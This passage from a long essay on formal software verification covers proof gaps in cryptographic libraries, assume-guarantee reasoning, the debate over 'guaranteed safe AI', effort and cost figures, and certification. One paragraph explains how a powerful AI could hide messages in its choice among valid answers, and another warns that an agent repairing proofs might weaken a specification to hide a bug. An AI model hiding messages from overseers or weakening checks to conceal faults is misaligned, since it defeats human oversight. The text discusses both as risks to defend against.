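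A different kind of error turned up in an implementation of ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Symbolic Software (2026) found that a description of some Intel vector instructions, assumed without proof, was logically false. Proofs that rely on it therefore establish nothing, even if a checker accepts them. The firm also reported two places where the running code departed from the standard. Cryspen fixed both by early March.

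The two companies are openly in dispute. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then merged the same fixes under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. The dispute may color the findings, but many of them are easy to check because the files are public and the arithmetic is simple. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides against Cryspen, reports that F\* checks the proofs for only 58.4% of the ML-KEM code that people deploy, and for none of the version for Arm phones. The 58.4% figure deserves an independent check.

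Bhargavan has since announced clearer documentation of what Cryspen's proofs cover, and Cryspen promised in *libcrux 0.0.4* to issue a security advisory for every release that fixes bugs. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how carefully the developers documented the limits of the proofs and in whether the proofs ran automatically with each change. Documenting the limits and automating the runs take little work compared with writing the proofs.

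### From verified parts to a whole system

Even if every component has a sound proof, someone has to show that the proofs fit together. The usual method is assume-guarantee reasoning. The engineer writes down what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. One component's guarantee can then serve as another's assumption.

In the infusion system, the patient-data interface assumes that the hospital's record belongs to the patient in the bed, and guarantees a weight in kilograms. The dose check assumes a weight in kilograms and guarantees an approved rate within the limits. The pump driver assumes an approved rate and guarantees the matching number of motor steps. When the components are combined, the assumptions about the weight and the rate are no longer needed, because the preceding component guarantees each one. The system still depends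 on the assumption that the record belongs to the right patient, because no component guarantees it.

The method needs care when components depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the driver is guaranteed to report that it is ready once it receives a command, and the check is guaranteed to send a command once the driver reports that it is ready. Both guarantees hold even if both components wait forever, so they don't prove that a command ever arrives.

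Circular promises do work for rules about what must never happen, as long as each promise depends only on the past. For example, the driver might guarantee that its next report of the dose will be correct if every command so far was within the limits, while the check guarantees that its next command will be within the limits if every report so far was correct. For something to go wrong, one of the two would have to fail first, and its promise rules that out. This argument is an induction over time, like the proof about the total dose, and it fails if both can go wrong at the same instant.

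What remains at the end is a theorem of the form "if A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ all hold, the system never exceeds the limit". Whenever the system does exceed the limit, at least one assumption must have failed. Therefore

P(limit exceeded) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + P(A₂ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails)

The following figures for one infusion are invented.

| Assumption | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| The meter is within 1 ml of the true dose | 1 in 1,000 |
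| A stop command reaches the pump and works in time | 1 in 10,000 |
| The check runs at every scheduled decision | 1 in 10,000 |
| Staff entered the right limit for this patient | 1 in 500 |

The sum is 0.0032, so the chance of exceeding the intended limit is at most 0.32%. A hospital that gives 100,000 infusions a year should expect no more than 320 such cases. The assumptions don't have to be independent. If a power cut disables the meter and the pump together, the formula counts the same accident twice, which only makes the bound looser.

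Without the proof, the sum would also include the chance of a bug in the dose check. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the bound would be 0.42%, so the proof removes about a quarter of it. If the hospital instead had staff scan the prescription, and this cut wrong limits from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000, the bound would fall to 0.27% without any proof. With these numbers the scanner is the better purchase, although the hospital could do both.

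The bound covers only the listed assumptions, and the PowerPC error in CompCert shows that people can miss some. The bound also depends on probabilities measured in ordinary use. An attacker who finds a way to make a stop command fail will use it every time, so the 1 in 10,000 figure no longer applies.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply this kind of argument to AI systems far more powerful than the infusion model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed surrounding such a system with three components.

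- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
- **Safety specification:** a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that establishes whether a proposed action meets the specification according to the world model, either always or with at least some stated probability.

An action takes effect only if it passes. The dose check is a tiny example, in which the world model describes how fast the pump runs and stops, the specification is Dmax, and the verifier is a single inequality. Nobody has to analyse the AI's parameters. That answers one objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used testing library. He argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Nora Ammann,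 a co-author of the proposal who wrote a reply to its critics, largely agrees with him about the parameters but says the proposal doesn't depend on analysing them.

His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. He would rather list the possible dangers and ask directly why each one would or wouldn't happen. Andrew Dickson, another critic, points to self-driving cars. Companies have spent heavily on making them safe and do use formal methods, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash, because its model of the road is only a rough approximation.

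Ammann replies that a model can be rough and still support a guarantee, provided it errs on the safe side. The 1 ml margin on the meter works this way, since the check relies only on the true dose being at most 1 ml above the reading. She would also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a fallback if they diverge.

This works only if a model can err on the side of safety without ruling everything out. Engineers know how large the error in a model of a pump can be. A model of a person reading a chatbot's answers would be safe if it allowed for the reader doing anything, but then no answer would ever pass. Ammann accepts much of this, and doesn't expect the approach to work for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. She has in mind electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems whose behaviour scientists understand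 well. But most of the threats Dickson lists as the worst involve people's bodies or minds. So the two disagree more about how much the provable part matters than about what can be proved.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested in 2023 that machines that synthesise DNA should come with proofs that they can't produce anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds says they are asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was near the limit of what researchers could do, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

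Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark never meant the machine to work out which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse all others. An engineer could prove that the machine's software enforces such a list, much as Amazon's researchers proved that Cedar refuses any request no policy permits. This version is feasible because it leaves the biology to the board, but the proof would not guarantee that the board was right. The list would also delay research on sequences the board had not yet approved.

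Ammann proposes an intermediate check that doesn't require simulating a body. A program would test whether any protein made by a virus could bind to a protein on the surface of human cells and help the virus get in. If none could, the virus couldn't infect anyone. Ammann admits that this can't be done yet. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which also need to enter cells. It covers only viral infection, so it would miss, for example, a gene that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

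Dickson argues that even with a perfect proof about a DNA machine, a buyer could check the logic but not whether the machine on the bench is the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. Dickson expects that someone would have to inspect the hardware repeatedly. Ammann would confirm the match with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, the methods behind attestation. The recent attacks on AMD's processors suggest that Dickson is right to expect inspections as well.

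A powerful AI could also hide messages in correct answers. If a scheduling problem has 1,024 equally valid solutions, the choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Engineers could often make the solution unique by adding a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the alphabetically first solution, but proving that no earlier solution exists can be much harder than finding a valid one.

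Tegmark and Omohundro also hope that people can get what they want from AI that solves problems without pursuing goals of its own. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable, because anyone can turn such a tool into an agent with a simple loop that queries it for a robot's next action, carries out that action and repeats. He also doubts that explicitly programmed software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. He supports using AI to write verified software, but as one safety measure among several.

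Omohundro mainly argues that proofs of safety are needed. He says that as AI systems get better at finding weaknesses, they will find every one that exists, so any complex system without such a proof is likely to be unsafe. That prediction looks stronger now than when he made it, given how many long-hidden bugs AI systems have found. But the need for proofs doesn't make it easier to write a world model.

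He also relayed forecasts that AI would match human experts at proving theorems by 2026. Dickson had agreed that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help much with models and specifications until it far surpassed human ability. The Signal project fits both predictions so far. AI agents wrote the proofs, while specifications took up most of the researchers' effort, even though the program operates in a much simpler environment than a hospital.

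The Safeguarded AI programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple set up with a budget of £59 million, aimed to show that the three components can work together on real industrial problems. By early 2025 it was paying researchers to develop a language for world models. In this language, a model can give a probability for one quantity and only a range for another, as with the 1 ml margin, and people are meant to be able to read and audit the model. Human experts would write the world model, while language models would suggest additions and look for surprising consequences. Defenders of the approach conceded at the time that they had no convincing demonstration.

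## Labour, skills and upkeep

Research groups and a few very large companies produced most of the verified software described so far. Others rarely produce any, and the usual explanation is that proofs take too much skilled labour. But developers have published effort figures for only a few dozen projects, and these figures are harder to compare than they look.

### Effort in 32 verified systems

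Huang and colleagues started their survey in December 2020 with a questionnaire, because many industrial projects never appear in academic journals. The answers covered 20 systems, and they kept ten. They then followed references through the literature until they had 65 candidates, and selected 32. Each has a mathematical proof of some of its required properties, and each is either publicly available or in production use. The current version of the survey dates from January 2026, but all the projects began in 2021 or earlier, so the figures show how much work proofs took before language models could write them.

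| System | Main properties proved | Thousands of lines | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B (nuclear reactor protection) | Functional correctness | 150 | 250 |
| iFACTS (air traffic control) | No run-time errors, functional correctness | 250 | over 50 |
| seL4 (operating-system kernel) | Functional correctness, security | over 10 | 31.2 |
| SHOLIS (helicopter operations on ships) | Functional correctness, security, timing | 27 | 19 |
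| CompCert (compiler) | Compiled program behaves like the source | 135 | 6 |
| s2n (Amazon's encryption library) | Functional correctness, security | 0.7 | over 3 |
| HACL\* (cryptographic library) | Functional correctness, security | 31 | under 1 |
| Quark (web browser) | Security | 976 | 0.83 |

The line counts in the table don't all measure the same thing. The table lists almost a million lines for Quark, which took ten months, and 700 for s2n, which took more than three person-years. But 969,000 of Quark's lines are WebKit, an existing browser engine that runs in isolated processes. The proof covers a kernel of 859 lines, which controls what those processes can reach. The 31,000 lines for an early version of HACL\* comprise 801 lines of specification, 22,926 lines of code and proof, and 7,225 lines of generated C. CompCert's total probably includes proofs too, since its developers wrote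 most of the program and its proof in the same language. The figure for seL4 leaves out about 200,000 lines of proof.

Some of the effort figures are also doubtful. Huang and colleagues give 37,000 lines and 8 person-years for the emergency software of a Dutch road tunnel in their table, but in the text they give 4,662 lines of Java and say a doctoral student modelled and analysed the system in two weeks. They also warn that researchers mostly publish successes. Teams that give up on a proof after several person-years probably don't write a paper about it, so the average effort of attempting a proof is likely to be higher than the published figures.

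### Three totals for seL4

Sources estimate that seL4 took 20, 25 or 31.2 person-years of work. Huang and colleagues divide the highest figure into 20.5 for the proof of functional correctness, 4.1 for the security proofs and 2 for checking the compiled program. The remaining 4.6 presumably went into designing and writing the kernel. The estimates of 20 cover only the proof of functional correctness.

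The 4.6 and the 20.5 add up to 25.1, which matches the 25 person-years that Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives for design, documentation, implementation and verification. According to a message on the seL4 mailing list, people often quoted that total around 2012, but should now use the figures from Klein, Andronick and colleagues' *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (2014). The message responded to an article claiming that software verified this way costs 25 times as much as software with no verification or testing. The article's figure may be the number of person-years, mistaken for a ratio.

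Developing the seL4 kernel and proving its functional correctness cost $362 per line, or about $3.1 million for 8,700 lines. That excludes one-off spending on tools and proof libraries, according to the seL4 team's blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016). Huang and colleagues cite an industry baseline of $1,000 per line for software that meets a demanding security standard but offers weaker assurance than seL4. However, a similar university team had earlier written a kernel called Pistachio, without proofs, for a half to a third of the cost of seL4. Proof was therefore cheap for buyers who would otherwise have paid for high assurance by traditional methods, but expensive for other buyers.

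### Does effort grow with the square of the size?

Most programs are much larger than seL4. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on defending software against AI-assisted attacks, estimates what it would cost to verify them. It combines three empirical findings:

- Effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof.
- The length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification.
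- The length of the specification grows roughly in proportion to the length of the code, at least for components of seL4.

Effort should therefore grow with the square of the code's length. Taking seL4 as 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, the effort E for a program of n lines is

E = 20 · (n / 10,000)² / s

where s is the factor by which AI speeds up the work. For 100,000 lines and no speed-up, E = 20 × 10² = 2,000 person-years. A tenfold speed-up reduces this to 200, which would keep 40 people busy for five years even if they could divide the work perfectly.

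Solving the formula for n gives the largest program that a given effort could cover. The essay sets the upper limit for a major project at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort needed to write the Linux kernel. This gives about 190,000 lines with no speed-up, 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one, which the essay rounds down to 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million. Because n is proportional to the square root of s, a hundredfold speed-up makes the largest feasible program only ten times longer. Linux now has about 40 million lines. Even if someone could repeat the seL4 proof in 8 person-years, as its developers estimate, Linux would need 8 × 4,000², or 128 million person-years.

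A Strange Attractor acknowledges that the estimate uses a single project as its reference and leaves out the work of writing specifications. The projects surveyed by Huang and colleagues allow a rough test. For Sizewell B's 150,000 lines, the formula without a speed-up predicts 20 × 15² = 4,500 person-years, but the work took 250. If effort grew in proportion to length, the prediction would be 300. For SHOLIS, the square rule predicts 146 person-years and proportional growth predicts 54, but the work took 19. These results don't support the square rule, but they can't establish another one either, because the projects used different tools from seL4 and proved different properties.

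The figure for Sizewell B may be low because engineers analysed one procedure at a time, beginning with those that call no others, and compared each with its own specification. In an operating-system kernel, by contrast, many functions change the same data, so each function has to preserve many conditions that other functions rely on. If both the functions and the conditions double in number, there are four times as many combinations to check. If a program of 100,000 lines instead consists of ten separate parts of 10,000 lines each, the square rule gives 10 × 20 = 200 person-years rather than 2,000, plus the work of specifying how the parts interact. Engineers who want to verify a large program therefore have good reason to split it up first.

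### The projects of 2026

The essay predicted that AI would speed up verification by a factor of three to ten over the next few years, unless someone made a major effort. DeepMind made such an effort for Signal, and its agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks. At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, that proof would have taken 650 person-years. It is unclear from DeepMind's announcements how many people took part, but even if 50 had worked full time for the four weeks, the total would be less than 4 person-years and the speed-up about 170. Agents tend to write longer proofs than people do, so the real factor is probably lower, but it would still be about 17 if nine out of ten lines were unnecessary.

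The assumption about speed looks too cautious, while the assumption that effort grows with the square of program size remains untested. To test it, researchers would need to apply the same method to programs of the same kind but different sizes. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs that libraries don't crash can't settle the question, because each entry point had its own proof, so the effort could grow in proportion to the number of entry points, rather than to the square of that number.

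When agents write the proofs, companies may quote only the model fees as the cost, which can sound very low. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fees for a 10,000-line component come to $5 a line, or $50,000 in total, and that two experts at $200,000 each spend a year writing and reviewing the specifications. The component then costs $450,000, or $45 a line, and eliminating the model fees would save only 11%.

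The time spent on specification limits how much AI can speed up a project by making proofs faster. If a project takes 8 person-years of proof and 2 of specification, and AI makes the proofs a hundred times faster, the total falls from 10 person-years to 2.08, a speed-up of less than five times. Even if the proofs took no time, the speed-up would be only five times unless the specifications also took less time.

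Companies can't safely cut spending on specifications. Independent reviewers read the specifications for Ironclad Apps, a set of verified server programs in Huang and colleagues' survey, and found three bugs in the specification of memory segmentation and two in that of SHA-1, a hash function. Fees also leave out the work of preparing code for verification, defining the processor's instructions, connecting the verified code to other software, and repairing proofs later.

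### What experts find difficult

In 2020 Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol put 30 questions about formal methods to 130 experts in the field. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*, list the obstacles to industrial use that came top:

1. Engineers lack proper training in formal methods.
2. Academic tools have limitations and nobody maintains them professionally.
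3. Companies have not properly integrated formal methods into the way they design products.
4. Formal methods have a steep learning curve.

Experts chose these answers from a list, which makes the answers easy to rank but gives little detail about what goes wrong in a particular project. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who had worked on proofs of program correctness. The interviews lasted about an hour each, and each person was asked to describe one project that succeeded and one that failed. One interview was excluded because the person turned out to lack relevant experience.

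| Difficulty | Interviewees who raised it (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automated tools are slow | 16 |
| Non-experts are hard to communicate with | 15 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| The proof itself is hard to construct | 12 |
| Tools have a steep learning curve | 12 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain | 12 |
| Verification needs well-defined requirements | 11 |
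| The cost may outweigh the benefit | 10 |

The questions were open-ended, so the ten people who mentioned cost did so unprompted, and the other 19 didn't necessarily disagree. The interviewees also had unusual experience. Of the original 30, 14 were students, mostly doctoral, and 17 had helped to develop tools they used. Most of the interviews covered industrial projects, but engineers who had looked at a proof assistant briefly and gone back to testing would not have been invited.

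Both studies rank lack of expertise first. In Huang and colleagues' survey, seven project teams reported that an average developer would find their methods difficult, and everyone who worked on the verified data-structure library EiffelBase2 obtained a doctorate in computer science. Yet in the same survey, the engineers on SHOLIS, a project of 19 person-years, took only a five-day course in the specification language and a ten-day course in SPARK, the programming language. The skill needed may depend on the method. An engineer can learn in weeks to write conditions beside code for an automated solver, but learning to direct a proof about a whole kernel in Isabelle takes much longer. AI agents have started to take over directing such proofs.

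Slow tools are another problem. One interviewee got annoyed if a proof took more than ten seconds. Engineers usually try many small changes before a proof goes through, so waiting several minutes each time can use up a day. They can speed up the solver by giving it fewer facts to consider, but then they have to work out which facts it needs. Brugger and colleagues conclude that automation is "both a blessing and a curse", because it saves labour until it fails, and then users get little help in finding out why.

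### A team of ordinary engineers

Engineers who have never written a proof see different obstacles. Li and colleagues at BAE Systems, a defence company, tried out tools on its safety-critical electronic-warfare software, which is written in C++. The work was part of a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, to make formal methods usable by ordinary developers. Their evidence is feedback from a single team, and they do not give the number of engineers or rank the complaints.

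The engineers made clear at the start that they had little interest in learning a new specification language, which ruled out proof assistants. Li and colleagues still tried some tools in which the programmer writes conditions beside the code. In one test, a five-line loop added the numbers from 0 to 9. Proving that the result is greater than zero took seven more lines of annotation, including a statement of which variables the loop changes and a reason why it stops. The engineers could see at a glance that it stops, so the exercise reduced their confidence in the tool.

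The team preferred tools that analyse code as it stands, but these also require labour. Together, the tools produced more than 160,000 warnings, about a quarter of them in library code that the team hadn't written. Many warnings indicated only a possible fault, so an engineer would have to check each one. Results also differed between tools. On a short program with several known bugs, two found nothing, one gave a single warning, another gave three, and IKOS gave 17 but missed a memory leak that a different tool had caught.

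The team also had no formal specification to verify the code against. Its documented requirements described the system as a whole, and the engineers recorded what individual functions should do only in their issue tracker, a list of tasks and bugs. Li and colleagues could not translate any of this directly into conditions for a prover, so they had to work out the conditions themselves. The engineers were used to thinking in test cases, and a team can write hundreds of those without deciding how the code should behave in general.

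### Keeping proofs valid

A finished proof needs upkeep because it depends on the code, the specification and the proof tool, all of which can change. Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 that the seL4 proof was the only one of its size that anyone had kept up to date while the software evolved, over almost a decade. Adding a large feature to the seL4 kernel takes 1.5 to 2 person-years. That is less than a tenth of the original proof effort, but few software companies would accept that much work for one feature.

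Small changes can take far less work. Amazon's proofs about s2n run again whenever a programmer changes the code, and in one year only three changes required anyone to edit a proof. An automated solver redoes most of the argument each time, so it doesn't matter if the new code computes the same result in a slightly different way. The amount of work also depends on what changes. FloVer is a verified program that checks bounds on rounding errors. FloVer's developers added division by writing one new case in the existing proofs, but they had to redo every proof about finite-precision arithmetic when they allowed numbers of different precision in the same calculation.

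A proof can also stop working when nobody has changed the code. In Ochem's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, describes this happening to code he had proved seven years earlier. The code, which securely copies data from one area of memory to another, was still correct, but the latest version of the prover could no longer prove it.

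SPARK passes each condition to automated solvers with a time limit. A solver uses rules of thumb to choose among many possible steps. A new version with different rules may be faster on most problems but run out of time on a few that the old version could solve. Multiplying two unknown quantities is a common source of trouble. In the infusion system, a solver might have to show that if the rate r is at most 15 ml/h, then the dose rΔ is at most 15Δ. This is obvious to a person, since Δ is positive, but a solver may run out of time if it has fifty other facts to combine. The engineer can add an assertion, an intermediate claim such as "rΔ ≤ 15Δ", just before the line that needs it. The solver proves the assertion separately and can then use it as a known fact.

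Ochem knew how to repair his proofs by finding the checks that failed, allowing the prover more time and adding assertions where necessary. He put the job off because it would take several days and the code already worked. Eventually he gave an AI agent the code, the tools and his original blog post. After some discussion of strategy, the agent worked for about an hour and the proofs passed. He then asked it to make them easier for the prover, and the agent reduced the time limit from 600 seconds to 120. The prover, rather than the language model, accounted for most of the running time.

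Ochem's company benefits if people believe SPARK is easy to maintain, and this is a single case. But he published the changes, so anyone with the tools can check them. The task suited an agent unusually well, because the code was known to be correct and already contained its specification and much of the reasoning. When the code itself has changed, a failed proof may reveal a real bug, and somebody has to make sure the agent doesn't hide it by weakening the specification.

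Proof maintenance also affects when a team should start. The people Brugger and colleagues interviewed recommended starting early, because programmers can then write code that is easy to verify. They also recommended verifying code that no longer changes much, since otherwise the proofs keep breaking. A team can't fully follow both recommendations. If agents can reliably repair proofs, the second matters much less, and Ochem's experience is a small piece of evidence that they can. Agents can't help a project that nobody runs, though, and Huang and colleagues found that many research teams had abandoned their verified systems soon after finishing them.

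### Will verification become common?

In December 2025 Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist known for his work on distributed systems, predicted that AI will make formal verification mainstream. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) notes that verifying the seL4 microkernel took 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of C. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. He argues that, for most software, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, so companies are right to go without the proofs.

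Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs much cheaper, and a proof checker will reject any invalid proof the model writes. He also expects AI to increase the need for proofs, because models now write more code than people can carefully review, and he would rather have a proof than a review. He imagines programmers stating the properties they want and never reading the code, just as they don't read what a compiler produces. He suspects the limit on adoption will eventually be how quickly people realise that formal verification has become practical.

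Suppose bugs in a 10,000-line component would cost its owner $200,000 over the component's lifetime, and a proof would prevent them all. At seL4's $362 a line, verified development would cost $3.6 million, far more than the bugs. With the invented figures used earlier, it would cost $50,000 in model fees and $400,000 in experts' time on specifications. The project would still cost more than twice as much as the bugs, although the proof alone would be well worth buying. Whether Kleppmann is right therefore depends mostly on how cheap specifications become.

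He accepts that the difficulty will move to writing the specification, but says this is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and that AI can help by translating between English and formal language. One objection is that many organisations have never decided precisely what their software should do, so there is nothing to translate. Eleven of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees thought that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or is of limited use without them. BAE's electronic-warfare team had no usable requirements for individual functions, even though its software is safety-critical. Companies that make less critical software, such as an ordinary booking website, have presumably decided even less.

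For example, the hospital's record may give no weight for the patient. The dose check could then refuse to start the pump, use the weight from the last visit, or assume a low weight to be safe. A programmer in a hurry will pick one, perhaps without telling anyone. An agent could prove that the code implements any of the three. It could also notice the gap and ask, which would be better, but a doctor or pharmacist would then have to spend time on the answer and take responsibility for it. Making the decision can be worth the effort. According to A Strange Attractor, engineers at AWS found that formal verification forced them to think more clearly about their designs.

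The reply is much weaker for properties that are already settled. Every company wants its programs not to crash or write outside their own memory, and a team translating a program into another language can use the old version as its specification. Kleppmann's prediction is therefore most likely to come true first for memory safety and faithful translations. For full correctness, it will probably come true where an exact standard already exists, as in cryptography, well before it does for teams whose requirements are scattered across an issue tracker.

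## Markets, liability and certification

Cheaper proofs won't by themselves make verification common, because the organisation that pays for a proof often gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose, in an invented example, that a small company maintains a software library with 1,000 users. A proof that the library never writes outside its own memory would cost $100,000. It would save each user $500 in emergency updates and downtime, and save the company $20,000 in repairs. The total benefit is

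1,000 × $500 + $20,000 = $520,000

which is more than five times the cost. But the company would spend $100,000 to save $20,000, so it doesn't commission the proof.

The users could cover the missing $80,000 by paying $80 each, and each would still be $420 better off. However, the proof would also protect users who paid nothing, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. A Strange Attractor describes this free-rider problem for open-source software such as OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and points out that cheaper proofs would solve it only in part. In the example, the company would pay for the whole proof itself only if the price fell below $20,000.

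The company might also pay the full price if the proof brought it other benefits. Let R be the profit from extra sales, T the cost of the tests that the proof replaces, and s the share of the users' $500,000 in losses that the company would otherwise have to compensate. The proof is worth buying if

20,000 + R + T + 500,000·s > 100,000

An R above $80,000, a T above $80,000 or an s above 16% would be enough on its own. R depends on the market, T on certification rules and s on liability law.

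### What buyers can see

The company could charge more for a verified library if buyers believed the verification claim. Suppose they think only one such claim in ten is backed by a useful proof. The claim is worth $50 to each user instead of $500, and the company can earn at most $50,000 from it. Even with the $20,000 saved on repairs, that is less than the proof costs. A rival could make the same claim without a proof and collect the same $50 per user. George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

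Buyers have reason to doubt claims that software is verified. Specialists still disagree about what "verified" means for the cryptographic library libcrux, and most buyers know far less than those specialists. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Mike Dodds, who has been on many of the company's sales calls, describes how a proof's caveats get lost. A proof about Amazon's cryptographic library came with a page of 30 or 40 caveats. On such projects, the client's engineers simplify the caveats, the chief technology officer hears only the result, and the public-relations team announces that the system has no bugs. The client is angry when a bug turns up three months later, even though nobody lied.

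The market also rewards speed. In 2001 the security researcher Ross Anderson argued that people prefer software that many others already use, so a company does better to release a product early and fix it later. A company that delays a release to finish a proof may lose more customers than it would have lost because of the bugs.

Testing suits companies that want early results, because a few tests may find a bug on the first day. A large proof brings little benefit until someone completes the main theorem. Potential clients ask Galois what they would get for a certain budget, and the answer is often only a set of definitions. When Dodds, of Galois, suggests four times as much time and eight times as much money, most of them don't call back. Many also have few tests or no code review, so he finds it hard to tell them that a proof is the best use of their money.

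Even makers of safety-critical products may not want more correctness. One told a colleague of Dodds that it neither won nor lost sales because of reliability or security. It did want help with compliance testing, because its engineers had to write millions of tests by hand before it could sell the product. Dodds sells formal methods, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little his clients want them. The average software company, which never consults a formal methods specialist, is presumably even less interested.

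### Companies that pay for proofs

Amazon has paid for formal verification of the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services. According to AWS, the engine handles over 1.2 billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, Amazon's paper about the engine, reports that engineers spent four years building a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It also reports that the new engine, which went into service in 2024, behaves the same as the old one and performs three times better. If each request takes a third of the processor time, Amazon needs a third as many processors for this work, and it can measure that saving in money.

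Proofs can make code faster because they let engineers try optimisations they would otherwise consider too risky. Cedar's shortcut of evaluating only the relevant policies is one example. Cook says in *An unexpected discovery* that over ten years at AWS, verified code has often been faster than the unverified code it replaced. Microsoft had a similar experience with the verified parser in its Hyper-V hypervisor.

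These results changed how advocates argue for proofs, according to the US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study of how the American military acquires software. For decades they had said that proofs were the best way to make software trustworthy, but they couldn't put a price on the added trust, while managers could easily see the added cost. The teams at Amazon and Microsoft argued instead that proofs would let them change critical software faster. An Amazon engineer who optimises the authorisation engine proves that the new code still meets the existing specification. An engineer who adds a feature first proves that the new specification is compatible with the old one, then that the code meets it. Without the proofs, each change would need long reviews and tests before release.

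The comparison has no control group. Amazon's old engine had grown over many years, and a careful rewrite without proofs might also have made it faster. But Amazon's decision makes sense even if proofs account for only part of the gain, because Amazon maintains and runs the engine and pays for the computing. In the invented example, a company that owned all 1,000 installations would gain the whole $520,000 and would buy the proof.

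### Proofs in place of tests in aviation

Certification can make testing expensive enough to justify the cost of a proof, provided the rules let the proof replace tests. Aviation's rules allow this. Most makers of airborne software get their products approved by following DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety.

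At level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program opens a valve if A and B are both true, or if C is true. The three conditions have eight combinations, and four tests are enough:

| A | B | C | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | opens |
| false | true | false | stays shut |
| true | false | false | stays shut |
| true | false | true | opens |

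The first two tests differ only in A, the first and third only in B, and the last two only in C. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, and a large program contains thousands of decisions. Engineers must also derive every test from a written requirement. A program that passes can still be wrong. For example, the tests could easily miss the faulty clamp that copies its input into a 16-bit variable, because none of them has to use a number above 65,535.

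DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some of the tests and reviews. The manufacturer must justify every assumption and justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. If proofs replace a component's tests, test coverage no longer applies, so the manufacturer must instead show that it has proved every requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the code contains nothing they don't call for. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer must also show that the property still holds in the compiled code. Some tests on the real hardware are still required.

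Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs for some of the software in its A380 airliner before the DO-333 supplement existed. An aircraft maker that has to test every function can save a lot this way. In the invented example, the company would buy the proof if it replaced more than $80,000 of tests. Dodds warns that certification rules often require particular tests, in which case a proof only adds to the cost. DO-333 removes some of those requirements, but a small supplier still has to find engineers who can write the proofs, and it has to convince a regulator that the tools are sound.

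Learned models don't fit DO-178C, under which engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement, because nobody can say which requirement a particular parameter of a neural network serves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on separate guidance. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers models that assist people or work with them. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first formal rule proposal for trustworthy AI. EASA also published a study with Collins Aerospace in 2023 on using formal methods to check learned models.

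The industry standard that would support rules for AI in aviation is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still a draft at the end of 2025, and it focuses on models whose training ends before they enter service. Without an accepted standard, a manufacturer has to agree with the regulator case by case on what evidence is enough, which makes it hard to estimate what certification will require before the project starts.

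### Railways, cars and medical devices

Railways have the longest record of buying formally verified software. For the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, engineers developed the safety-critical software with the B method. They wrote an abstract specification, turned it into a program in small steps, and proved that each step preserved the specification. The program had about 86,000 lines of code in Ada, a language common in safety-critical systems. Proof replaced unit tests, and the developers reported that later testing found no errors in the software.

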